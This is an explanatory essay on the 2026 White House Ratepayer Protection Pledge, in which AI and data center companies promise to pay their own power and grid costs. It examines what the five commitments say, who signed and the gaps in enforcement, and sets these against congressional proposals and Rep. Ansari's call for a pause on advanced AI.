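# The White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the debate over binding rules for frontier AI

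## The pledge, Ansari's demands and how they came to be compared

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a set of five voluntary commitments under which AI and technology companies promise to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades that their data centers need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026. In July the Trump administration extended the pledge to utilities, data center developers and state governors. The pledge itself sets no legal penalty for companies that break it.

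The commitments cover power supply, local jobs and grid reliability, not what AI models can do or how their makers test them. The pledge is still relevant to the debate over AI safety law because several signatories also build the most capable AI models, and Congress has passed no general safety law for those models. On November 4, 2026, the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. She was asking for legislation, whereas the government had accepted a promise on power bills from largely the same industry.

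### Rates, regulators and promises

A ratepayer is a household or business that buys electricity from a utility at regulated rates. Most American utilities have a local monopoly on delivering power, so a state utility commission must approve their rates. The commission also decides who pays for investments in the grid. Suppose a utility builds a substation and several miles of high-voltage line to serve one new data center. The commission can make the data center pay for all of it, or it can let the utility recover the money through everyone's bills, in which case households help pay for equipment they did not need. This is usually called cost shifting, and the pledge's stated purpose is to prevent it.

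The customers at issue are mostly hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Much of their new demand for power comes from AI, including frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their time. Google also trains frontier models itself. OpenAI, which is known for its models rather than its data centers, signed the pledge too, and its models need the same electricity.

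A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. A binding rule is a duty in law, regulation or contract that a court or agency can enforce. One example is a law that Florida Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May 2026, which by his account would prevent utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*). The state could act against a utility that ignored such a law, whereas a company that ignores the pledge risks bad publicity and the president's annoyance. White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios described roughly this second kind of accountability at the March signing, when he told Trump that the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people."

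The pledge can still lead to binding obligations. Companies that sign it promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states. Once a company signs a power contract, or a commission approves a special rate for data centers, the company must pay whether or not it still supports the pledge. So the pledge may matter less as an obligation than as a starting point for those negotiations.

### From the State of the Union to the signing

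President Trump announced the pledge in the State of the Union address of February 24, 2026, but gave few details. The seven companies signed it eight days later. By then, electricity prices had risen 6.3% in a year on the government's consumer price index, according to Newsday (2026), and anger about power prices had helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. Trump said the companies "need some PR help" because people thought that a new data center would push up their electricity prices, which he said was "not going to happen."

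That remark shows that Trump saw public opinion as a large part of the problem. It does not amount to an admission that the pledge was a publicity exercise, though critics could read it that way. A company can need better publicity and also mean to pay its bills, and on the same occasion Trump said the companies would fully cover the cost of the added power production, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. During the midterm campaign he was still saying that data centers needed "a little public relations help," according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

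The administration also presented the pledge, from its first day, as an alternative to a ban. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called it a much better approach to affordability than the "total ban on new data centers" that he attributed to Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are also sponsors of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would put into law much of what Ansari asked for in November.

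Trump also issued a proclamation on the pledge, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at volume 91, page 11439. A proclamation is a formal statement by the president. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, and the states hold most of the power over retail electricity rates. In March, experts said the pledge was probably not enforceable at the federal level because states regulate most of the electricity supply, Newsday reported.

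### The July expansion and the number of signatories

On July 23 Trump held a second signing, at the Environmental Protection Agency, and brought in utilities, developers and governors. He promised that electricity bills "will actually come down," reasoning that data centers would build more generating capacity than they needed and send the surplus power to the grid. Boak said it was unclear whether consumers would see real savings, given how fast demand was growing.

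Reports of the expansion gave different totals. Boak quoted the White House as saying that "nearly 200 additional stakeholders" had joined, a figure that included governors but not the March signatories. *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* (Moon, 2026) gave the administration's figure as more than 200 firms. The two numbers are close enough that they may describe the same group, with the original seven companies added in one case. The figure of 23 covers only governors, all of them Republicans.

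The largest count best reflects the pledge as it now stands. On its pledge page, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, the White House claims more than 300 organizations in four groups: governors, hyperscalers and AI companies, utilities and cooperatives, and data center developers. The page lists about 325 names. The White House does not date the signatures, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise since July comes from new signatories and how much from a different way of counting.

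Just under 50 of the names on the list are companies that build, own or use data centers, including the original seven. Nearly all the others sell or deliver electricity, and many are small rural cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their customers. The total somewhat overstates the number of independent organizations. For example, American Electric Power appears with seven of its subsidiaries, and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association appears with local cooperatives of the kind it represents. No governors are on the list, although the White House counts them as one of the four groups.

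Anthropic, a leading AI developer and the maker of the Claude models, is also not a party to the pledge, so the pledge is not a commitment by the whole frontier AI industry.

The White House adds that the signatories cover roughly 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and that the pledge protects 263 million people. The 80% figure measures the size of the participating utilities, because all the power a signatory utility delivers counts toward it, whether or not the utility serves any data centers. It does not measure the share of data center demand that comes from companies that have promised to pay for it, which a worried ratepayer would want to know.

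Skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, had asked how anyone could enforce the pledge when state regulators, power buyers and power sellers set the prices. The White House replied that it now had commitments from all of them. But its list includes governors and no state utility commissions, which decide who pays at the big investor-owned utilities. Governors do have influence, since in many states they appoint the commissioners. The reply is also stronger for cooperatives and city-owned utilities, many of which set their own rates without a commission's approval.

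In practice, a governor's signature also lasts only as long as the governor stays in office, because a successor has no duty to honor a voluntary pledge. Greg Abbott of Texas was among the 23 governors who signed. The Democratic nominee, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned against him on data centers, saying "We're all footing the bill." In November, Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). A new governor who campaigned against data centers may well want stricter terms than the pledge contains.

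### Ansari's post and the September letter

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3. The next day, Ansari posted on X that the top of the party's agenda "on day 1" had to be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of an industry she called "out of control," and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Tom's Hardware reported the post on November 5 in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

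Ansari's short statement of priorities did not say which systems count as advanced, how long a pause would last or who would lift it. Sanders and Casar's bill addresses the last question by continuing the pause until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. A majority in both chambers would not guarantee that Ansari's demands became law, because Trump will still be in office when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation and agreement in Congress as elusive.

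Ansari had made milder requests about AI before the election. In mid-September she circulated a letter among House Democrats urging the administration to "lead a coordinated international effort" toward a global framework for AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. On September 17 her office announced that more than 40 House colleagues had joined her, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. She also signed a letter from Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asking Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

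The September letter asked a president to lead, while the November post set out what a Democratic Congress should do itself. The election is the obvious reason for the change in audience, but whether it gave Ansari a mandate for her proposals is less clear.

### What voters objected to

In its story on Ansari's post, Tom's Hardware noted that the backlash against AI data centers came from worries about utility bills, noise and other effects of power-hungry campuses, as well as worries about AI. The story also said that a majority of Americans voted against data centers, which is an overstatement because data center regulation was not on most ballots. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), there were 41 local measures, most of them for bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centers won all but two. However, these results come from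 places where somebody had already organized a vote.

The national evidence comes from exit polls. Reason, citing NBC News's exit poll, reported that a majority of voters called AI data centers either crucial or a major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from its exit polls that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most Republicans shared that view even as they voted for Republican candidates. CBS and NBC have shared an exit poll in past elections, so these reports may well rest on the same interviews and should probably not count as separate findings.

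In an NBC poll in October, by contrast, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. The results are compatible, because a voter who puts the cost of living first can still count data centers as a major factor, particularly if that voter blames them for the electric bill. Reason made this argument, but also reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It attributed this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centers, which left little to gain from the issue. That is plausible but hard to test. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, put more weight on the issue, concluding that opposition to data centers helped shape key races while political groups favorable to AI struggled to turn their spending into victories.

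Opposition to data centers had grown during the year, from 49% in an early Annenberg poll to 61% by the summer. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported the rise alongside complaints about noise, property values, water and utility bills. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connected the anger to affordability, but also to fears that AI itself would take jobs and leave people with less control. Still, a person can vote against a nearby data center without having any view on superintelligence. The polls are good evidence for Ansari that voters are unhappy with the AI industry, but much weaker evidence that they want a pause in research.

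### The pledge beside the demands

The pledge is about the power bills that many voters complained about, while Ansari's three demands mostly concern what the companies are building inside the data centers. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the pledge and also develop AI, work that a pause could stop. A company could keep all its power commitments and still train a model that Ansari would want to ban, and a pause on advanced AI would not determine who pays for a substation that a utility has already built.

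The administration's preference for agreements over legislation connects the two. The pledge is the more open arrangement, since anyone can read its terms and look up who signed. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that in early October Democrats were still pressing the White House over an AI framework it had kept secret.

Regulators also have more authority over electricity costs than over frontier AI. State utility commissions, which existed long before the pledge, set electricity rates and can order a data center to pay for its own grid connection whether or not the company has promised to. If the pledge fails, ratepayers can take their complaint to a commission. Congress has created no agency with comparable authority over frontier models, which is why Sanders and Casar propose a new one.

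## What the five commitments say and what they leave out

The March text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* has a preamble and five numbered commitments, each stating what companies will do and why. The firmest language is in the preamble, where President Trump calls on the companies to supply all the energy for their data centers and pay its full cost "no matter what." The companies themselves agree to something looser. They agree to protect consumers from price hikes that data centers cause and to lower electricity costs in the long term, "including by" carrying out the five commitments.

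The word "including" makes the five commitments part of a wider promise. A company that carried out all five would arguably still have broken that promise if its data centers pushed up household bills. This would be very hard to prove, because electricity prices rise for many reasons and the text gives no way to separate them. Anyone checking on a company therefore has to start with the numbered commitments.

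### New power supply

Companies commit to "build, bring, or buy" the generation needed to meet their new energy demand, and to pay its full cost. A company can build its own power plant or sign a contract for a new plant's output. The pledge doesn't define "bring," but it probably covers arranging for another firm to add a plant along with the data center. The plants must be "new or otherwise additive," meaning they add to the total supply of power. Otherwise a data center could buy up an existing plant's output and leave other customers to pay for a replacement.

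A regulator could compare the new capacity a company has paid for with the peak demand of its data centers. However, the pledge does not specify where the new plants must be or when they must start running. Suppose a company opens a 500-megawatt data center in Virginia in 2027 and pays for 500 megawatts of solar panels in Texas that start running in 2029. The totals match, but Texas has a largely separate grid, so households in Virginia get almost nothing from the new panels.

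It is also unclear which plants count. The law firm Perkins Coie suggested in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that new gas plants, restarted nuclear plants and existing contracts with plants under construction might all qualify. Google's plan to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa seems to qualify easily, since it would add power even though the plant is old. A contract with a plant that already runs, such as Amazon's with the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is harder to count unless the plant would have closed without the money.

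The commitment covers "new energy demands" but doesn't specify the date after which demand counts as new. Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* raised the question of whether the pledge applies to data centers that already existed or were under construction when the companies signed. The natural reading excludes existing demand, but the wording could include or exclude a half-built campus, and the companies had a great deal of construction under way in March.

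"Where possible" limits only the last part of the commitment, in which companies say they will add extra capacity for the broader public. Companies can therefore skip this part if they find it impractical, even though Trump's July promise of lower bills rested on that extra capacity.

Some critics think the commitment asks too much. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump’s AI ratepayer protection* that electricity law normally lets any customer buy from new or existing plants, and that the companies had compromised too much to keep public acceptance. The objection is fair where there is spare power. But where supply is tight, a very large buyer that takes an existing plant's output leaves others, usually a utility's other customers, to pay for the next plant.

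R Street's more practical objection is that many utilities build power plants themselves and spread the cost and risk across all their customers, so a company that wants to keep this commitment may have no legal way to bring its own supply to a data center. Jeff Dennis, who directs the Electricity Customer Alliance, said in NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* that utilities disagree about whether customers should be able to obtain their own power, and that this part of the pledge has been harder to work out than the rest.

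### Delivery infrastructure

Companies will also pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure, such as lines and substations, that their data centers require. This is probably the easiest commitment to check, because a utility's engineers study what equipment a large customer needs and estimate its cost before connecting them. A regulator can compare that estimate with what the customer paid.

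The pledge does not make clear how much companies owe for equipment that many customers share. The text includes "adequate network upgrade costs," meaning the costs of reinforcements deeper in the grid. Suppose a utility needs a new regional line by 2035 but builds it in 2028 because a data center is coming. The data center may owe the whole cost of the line, the cost of building it seven years early, or a share based on its use of the line. The word "adequate" does not specify which. The current pledge page has companies cover "network upgrade costs," without "adequate." This is firmer, but the page is a summary, not the text that the seven companies accepted in March.

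The companies also cannot settle these costs alone. State commissions have a role, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides how customers share the cost of the high-voltage transmission system. Perkins Coie noted that the pledge leaves the companies and regulators to work out the cost framework.

The delivery commitment is only one of the pledge's five, though it is easily mistaken for the whole. In *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (July 2026), the White House listed deals that it credited to the pledge. Under one of them, Meta pays all the costs of connecting its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. That satisfies the delivery commitment, but it does not show who pays for the power plants that supply the site.

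### Payment whether or not the power is used

The third commitment addresses the risk that a utility builds for a data center and the data center then uses less power than expected. Companies will "voluntarily negotiate new, separate rate structures" with utilities and states, and will pay those rates for power and equipment brought online for them "whether they use the electricity or not." Lawyers call this arrangement take-or-pay.

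In an illustrative case, a utility builds capacity that costs $100 million a year for a single data center, which uses only 60% of it. The costs are fixed, so the utility has to recover the full $100 million from someone, and it has no other buyer for the spare power.

| What the data center must pay for | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the power it uses | $60 million | $40 million |
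| Its use, with a minimum payment of 85% | $85 million | $15 million |
| All of it, as in the pledge's wording | $100 million | Nothing |

A minimum payment is a charge a customer owes for reserved power whether or not it uses the power. It changes the bill only when the customer's use falls below the minimum. If the data center in the example used 90% of the plant, it would pay $90 million under either of the first two arrangements, and other customers would pay $10 million.

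The last row depends on a generous reading of the pledge. Companies promise to pay "these rates" regardless of use, and "these rates" are whatever they have negotiated. If a utility agreed to an 85% minimum, a company that paid it could say it had kept the third commitment, even though others still paid $15 million a year. A critic could answer that the first commitment requires companies to pay the "full cost" of new generation. Both readings are plausible, and the pledge names nobody to decide between them.

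The word "voluntarily" affects the meaning even though the pledge itself is voluntary. Signatories promise to negotiate but not to reach an agreement, and the text has no fallback if the talks fail. It also doesn't stop a signatory from opposing a strict rate when a utility proposes one to a state commission. The administration's fact sheet on the March signing, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (White House, 2026), left the word out and described the companies as negotiating separate rates and committing to pay them.

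The pledge also doesn't say how long the duty to pay lasts, and the duty covers only infrastructure that a utility has "brought online." A company might cancel a project while the power plant is half built, or leave after five years when the utility still has thirty years of plant costs to recover. These risks are realistic. In March, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Meta was in talks to lease the expansion site, so another company may well use it, but utilities cannot count on finding a replacement everywhere.

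Contracts can deal with these cases, and some did before the pledge. Power Magazine described a framework that Google first adopted in early 2025, in which large customers sign long-term contracts with guaranteed minimum payments and put up collateral upfront. AARP's *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill* suggested similar terms for South Carolina, including financial security in case a project closes and payment of the remaining infrastructure costs if the company leaves. The pledge doesn't require these terms, although a company that took its promise seriously could agree to them.

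### Local jobs and grid resilience

The other two commitments require less. Companies will invest in the communities where they build, hire locally and set up training programs. A county could count a data center's local employees, but the text sets no minimum number or share, so a company could meet the commitment with a few hires and one course. State utility commissions have no obvious role here either. A city or county that wanted more could write hiring terms into a permit or a tax agreement.

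Some companies have offered their own specifics. When it signed, Google said it would train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices nationwide. Meta announced a four-week training pilot for fiber technicians in Ohio, whose graduates get a guaranteed job offer. Google's figures can at least be checked, but they are national totals, and the pledge is about the places where the data centers are.

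Under the resilience commitment, companies will coordinate with grid operators and, "whenever possible," make their backup generators available when power is scarce. This could be valuable because data centers have a lot of backup generation that sits idle most of the year. A grid operator could measure how many megawatts a company offered and how much of that capacity ran during an emergency.

But the company decides what is possible. A data center has backup generators to keep its own servers running, and its managers will most want to hold them in reserve during a grid emergency. The text also leaves open whether companies would provide this power free or expect payment. The fact sheet, as Power Magazine quoted it, again omits the qualifier and describes the companies as making backup generation available in emergencies.

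### Missing terms

The pledge lacks several things that a contract or a regulation of this kind would normally contain:

- penalties for a company that breaks a commitment, or a right for ratepayers to sue
- independent audits
- a duty to report contracts, payments or power use
- targets in dollars or megawatts
- deadlines
- a method for calculating "full cost"

*The Future of Data Center Power* (2026), written by lawyers at ArentFox Schiff for National Law Review, points out that the pledge includes no penalties and no right to sue. Power Magazine noted that it also lacks audits and a cost method, and asked the industry whether dollar or megawatt obligations might follow.

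The most serious gap is that the pledge doesn't specify how utilities should calculate cost. Suppose a utility sells 900 megawatt-hours from old plants at $50 each, and a data center then needs another 100 from a new plant at $90. If the utility averages the costs, every customer pays $54 per megawatt-hour, $4 more than existing customers paid before. If the data center pays the full $90, other customers still pay $50. The pledge's wording favors the second method, since companies are to pay the full cost "of those resources," but a utility that used the first could still say that the data center was paying its share because it paid the same rate as everyone else.

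A still broader definition would include data centers' effect on market prices. Perkins Coie noted that the pledge does not address competition for natural gas, copper and gas turbines, which can raise costs even for utilities that serve no data centers. Anthropic has not signed the pledge, but in February it went further than the pledge on some of these price effects. According to Power Magazine, it promised to cover price increases that its demand causes where new supply has not yet come online, although it was still working out how to handle data centers that it leases.

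The lack of reporting makes it hard to tell what the pledge has changed. In July, the White House credited it with results including at least $1.4 billion for Indiana customers over 15 years, from the utility company NiSource's arrangements with Amazon and Alphabet. But Indiana regulators had approved a deal between Amazon and NIPSCO, a NiSource utility, before the March signing, and Power Magazine put the projected savings from that deal at about $1 billion. At least part of the Indiana money therefore comes from an agreement that predates the pledge.

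Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Intelligence, told Latitude Media that without binding contracts or tariff language the pledge was "basically a big press event." The Cato Institute's expert endorsed the pledge's purpose in *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says*, but agreed that it had little force. The best reply is that details belong in local contracts, since no single dollar figure could suit every utility in the country. That is a good reason to leave rates out of a national text, but not to leave out reporting, because companies could publish an annual account of what they had paid, and for what, without waiting for a regulator.

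The text mentions AI as a use for data centers and a source of electricity demand. It has no provision on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft or deciding when to release them.

### What the July signatories promised

The July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* repeats the five commitments almost word for word and adds a one-sentence addendum in which the signers pledge to implement the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." It has signature lines only for the 23 governors. The document supports a weaker claim than EPA (2026) made when announcing the July expansion, which it described as extending the companies' obligations across "the full chain of parties" whose decisions affect a family's bill.

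The governors thus promise to use public office to carry out the pledge, which hyperscalers cannot do. A governor can propose a law or press a commission to act. But as AARP explained after South Carolina's Henry McMaster signed, a governor's signature cannot by itself change an electric rate or a utility contract. Thephrase "the greatest extent possible" also leaves each governor to judge how hard to try. In the addendum, the governors also promise to protect consumers "while developing the infrastructure" that American economic and technological leadership needs. They may find it hard to do both when a county wants to keep data centers out.

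The utilities' promises are less clear, because the commitments do not fit utilities. The commitment to negotiate a separate rate, for example, makes little sense for a utility, which would be negotiating with itself. In *Minnesota Cooperatives Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the Minnesota Rural Electric Association described the five commitments as those of developers and technology companies, and said it supported the "principles" behind them. Pierce, in a local newspaper, quoted a spokeswoman for an Oklahoma cooperative as saying that participants pledge to support policies and practices that protect ratepayers from price increases.

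Larger utilities mostly presented the pledge as something they were already doing. In the statements collected in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), PPL pointed to its existing "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs," and Oklahoma Gas & Electric to a large-load tariff it had proposed. A large-load tariff is a separate set of rates and contract terms for customers with very high power demand, and it takes effect once regulators approve it. These statements suggest that the pledge required little new of the utilities. The statements are still useful because utilities draft most of the rates that commissions consider, and a hyperscaler cannot control what a utility asks other customers to pay.

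Developers are a simpler case because they build data centers, often for other companies to lease. The five commitments therefore apply to them much as they do to the original seven. Their signatures help because the March text refers to companies and "their data centers" without settling whether the owner or the tenant has to pay. If both have signed, at least one of them has promised to pay, but the text still does not divide the bill between them.

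Duke Energy's signature gave North Carolina officials a promise to hold it to, but they still needed the state utilities commission to make that promise binding. Duke signed in July while it was seeking higher rates in the state. A proposed settlement would raise residential rates at one of its two utilities there by about 9.5% over two years, by the attorney general's estimate. This did not break the pledge, which covers only costs from data centers. But Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat who had not signed the pledge, called for a "legally binding large-load tariff," according to *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally* (McLaughlin, 2026). Attorney General Jeff Jackson asked Duke to make the same promise to the commission in writing, "where it can be enforced." Duke said it supported the principle and announced its own framework, with long-term commitments from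 data centers and financial protection against canceled projects. The proposed settlement would also require Duke to join a fast-track process for setting large-load rates.

### The legal effect of the proclamation

Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (White House, 2026) goes further than the pledge in one respect. It says the companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. The pledge does not use that word, and in it the companies only "agree to protect" consumers from price hikes.

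The guarantee is in the proclamation's introduction, and the two clauses that follow do not make it enforceable. One declares that the pledge's commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States." The other records that seven companies accepted the terms on March 4. Neither orders a company or a federal agency to do anything. Trump cited the Constitution and the laws in general, but no specific statute that would let him regulate electricity bills.

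A proclamation with no legal authority behind it can only urge; the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls it "at best hortatory." This one would probably bind nobody even if Trump had that authority, because it doesn't order anyone to do anything. The official version, the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), adds no duty. A household whose bill went up could not sue a company over the guarantee.

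The proclamation may still be useful as an argument. The ArentFox Schiff lawyers expected consumer groups and others to cite the "national policy" wording in rate cases, where state commissions set a utility's rates, as evidence of how the industry thinks costs should be divided. They added that FERC could refer to the pledge when judging whether a new connection protects existing customers, and that communities could use it against developers who had not signed. A commission would still have to apply its own state's law, and a developer who never signed could fairly answer that it had promised nothing. The argument should work best against signatories such as Amazon and Meta, which would find it awkward to tell a state commission that households should share the cost of a substation after promising at the White House to pay for it.

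## Whether the power commitments should stay voluntary or become law

State utility commissions can already order data centers to cover the costs they create. Congress can push the commissions to do so, or write its own rules for the interstate grid. Since March, proposals in Congress have ranged from making state commissions consider the question to taking data centers off the grid entirely. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for one of the mildest proposals, but the Senate blocked it. On December 1 Congress passed a much larger energy bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which would make data centers pay more for high-voltage transmission. The bill was still awaiting President Trump's signature on December 3, as Sweeney reported in *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

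Few people in Washington now argue that voluntary commitments are enough. Even Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted to put the pledge "into statute." The disagreement is mostly about how much a law should require and whether Congress or the states should write it.

### The case for a voluntary pledge

The first signing came eight days after Trump announced the pledge. Legislation has been much slower. The bill that the House passed in September dates from June, and if the Senate had passed it too, states would have had until 2028 to finish considering it. This comparison favors the pledge a little, because signing a promise takes less time than carrying it out, and most of this one needs a power contract or a commission's approval before any money changes hands. But companies are signing those contracts now, and terms that a company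 accepts in 2026 because of the pledge could cover a data center that a 2028 rule would reach too late.

On the day of the signing, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Welcomes Trump’s Tech Energy Pledge, Warns Against Mandates and Unequal Treatment* (2026) argued for keeping the commitments voluntary. Juan Londoño, the group's chief regulatory analyst, said that regions differ too much for a single rule. In some markets a dedicated power plant is the most efficient way to serve a data center, while in others new transmission lines would benefit both the company and households more. A national mandate could force companies to choose the worse option.

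That is a good argument against a law that prescribes how a data center gets its power, but a much weaker one against a law that only assigns the cost, since a company that has to pay for whatever its data center requires can still choose between a gas plant and a transmission line. Londoño was also defending a looser arrangement than the one the companies signed. He described them as free to invest in generation, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates, but the pledge commits them to all three.

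Londoño added that data centers could lower other customers' bills, because they bring utilities steady revenue that helps pay for the grid. This can happen. For example, if a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour carries $100 of those costs. A new data center then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours at the same rate as everyone else.

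- If serving it adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, the charge falls to about $92 per megawatt-hour. The data center pays about $183 million, well above the cost it caused.
- If serving it adds $300 million a year, the charge rises to about $108. The data center pays about $217 million, and other customers cover the remaining $83 million.

A rule requiring the data center to pay at least the cost it caused would change nothing in the $100 million case and would protect other customers in the $300 million case. So the possibility that data centers lower bills is a reason not to assume that they do harm, but not much of a reason to oppose a rule.

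The alliance also objected to singling out data centers when factories and other large customers place similar demands on the grid. This seems right in principle, since a steel mill and a data center that each need the same kind of new substation create the same cost. But the objection supports a law that covers every large customer rather than no law. The pledge also covers only data centers, although the companies agreed to that.

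Keeping the promise is also in companies' own interest because they need public consent to build. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, representing $156 billion in potential investment, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's 2026 Brookings Institution essay, *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*. A company known for pushing costs onto households might find its next site harder to get, even without court action.

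Paying for power may not make the public much more willing to accept data centers. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup poll in which 7 in 10 Americans opposed the construction of data centers, but only 15% of the opponents gave higher utility bills or energy costs as a reason. Half mentioned the effect on resources, and 14% mentioned negative views of AI. If people would oppose a data center regardless of who pays for its power, a company has less to gain from paying.

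Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, used the same concern about consent to argue for legislation. In September he warned that if people believed each new data center would raise their bills, communities would reject projects and China would gain ground. A rule could reassure people more than a promise because they would not have to trust the company.

### The case for enforcement

Klaus and MacCarthy support the pledge but think it needs state law behind it. Their essay discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all signatories, donate to Brookings. Those donations are relevant to their praise of the pledge, though they also recommend binding rules for the same companies.

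Klaus and MacCarthy start from two risks to ratepayers. The first is higher bills. Utilities will need hundreds of billions of dollars of new plants and lines to meet data center demand, and under ordinary rates all customers share that cost. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a projection by the consulting firm ICF that residential rates will rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 without new rate structures. The second risk is stranded investment, which is equipment a utility builds for customers who never arrive or soon leave. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that as much as half of the large data centers announced for 2026 might never materialize.

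The two risks partly offset each other. If half the data centers never open, utilities can build fewer new plants, as long as they find out before they build. But a commission has to approve rates before anyone knows which data centers will open, so it needs protection against both outcomes.

Klaus and MacCarthy think the pledge contains the right remedies. Separate rates would keep other customers from paying for new plants and lines, and payment "whether they use the electricity or not" would cover equipment that sits idle. But states control most of what goes into a retail rate, and they have so far adopted only parts of these remedies. Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a bill that would have barred utilities from charging regular customers for data center costs. Texas required large customers to pay the up-front costs of connecting to the grid but rejected separate rates.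 California only told its commission to study whether costs were shifting.

Klaus and MacCarthy therefore want state legislatures to set the policy and direct their commissions to implement it. They suggest that the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, or an independent body could draft a model large-load tariff for commissions to adapt. This would help small commissions that have never had to divide the cost of a gigawatt campus. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration wants to take a different approach by limiting a state tax exemption to data centers that meet certain standards, including paying for new generation. Klaus and MacCarthy put the exemption at more than $517 million a year by 2030–31.

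Anya Draves of the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy pointed out a weakness in relying on the states. A state that imposes strict terms may lose data centers, with their jobs and tax revenue, to a state that doesn't. Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, can probably take that risk more easily than a state still hoping for its first large campus. This is one of the better reasons for a federal minimum, which companies could not avoid by moving to another state.

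Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, thinks the pledge "does nothing to help consumers," Draves reports, because states and their commissions, not the White House or the technology companies, control electricity markets and rate structures. Peskoe is right about who decides, but "nothing" seems too strong. A company can accept a strict contract voluntarily, and a commission has an easier job when the customer isn't fighting the rate. The objection also applies to any federal law that leaves the final decision with the states, as the House bill would.

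Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez judged the pledge by what consumers experience. Asked about it at a news conference in March, she said that "people aren't feeling it. It's not working," according to Mollenkamp in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*. This is a fair test because the administration promised lower bills, but she applied it far too early, within weeks of the signing and years before most new power plants could open.

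Household bills also don't reliably show whether any one company has kept its pledge, because many other factors affect them. A fall in natural gas prices, for example, could hide costs that a data center had shifted to other customers. Utility commissions deal with the easier question of who paid for a particular power plant or line.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, on June 18, according to Ripon Advance's *Evans’ bipartisan bill to protect electric customers passes House committee* (2026). It would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). State regulators would have to consider a standard that makes large customers pay the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrades needed to serve them.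 The standard would also require financial assurances to cover those upgrades, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026).

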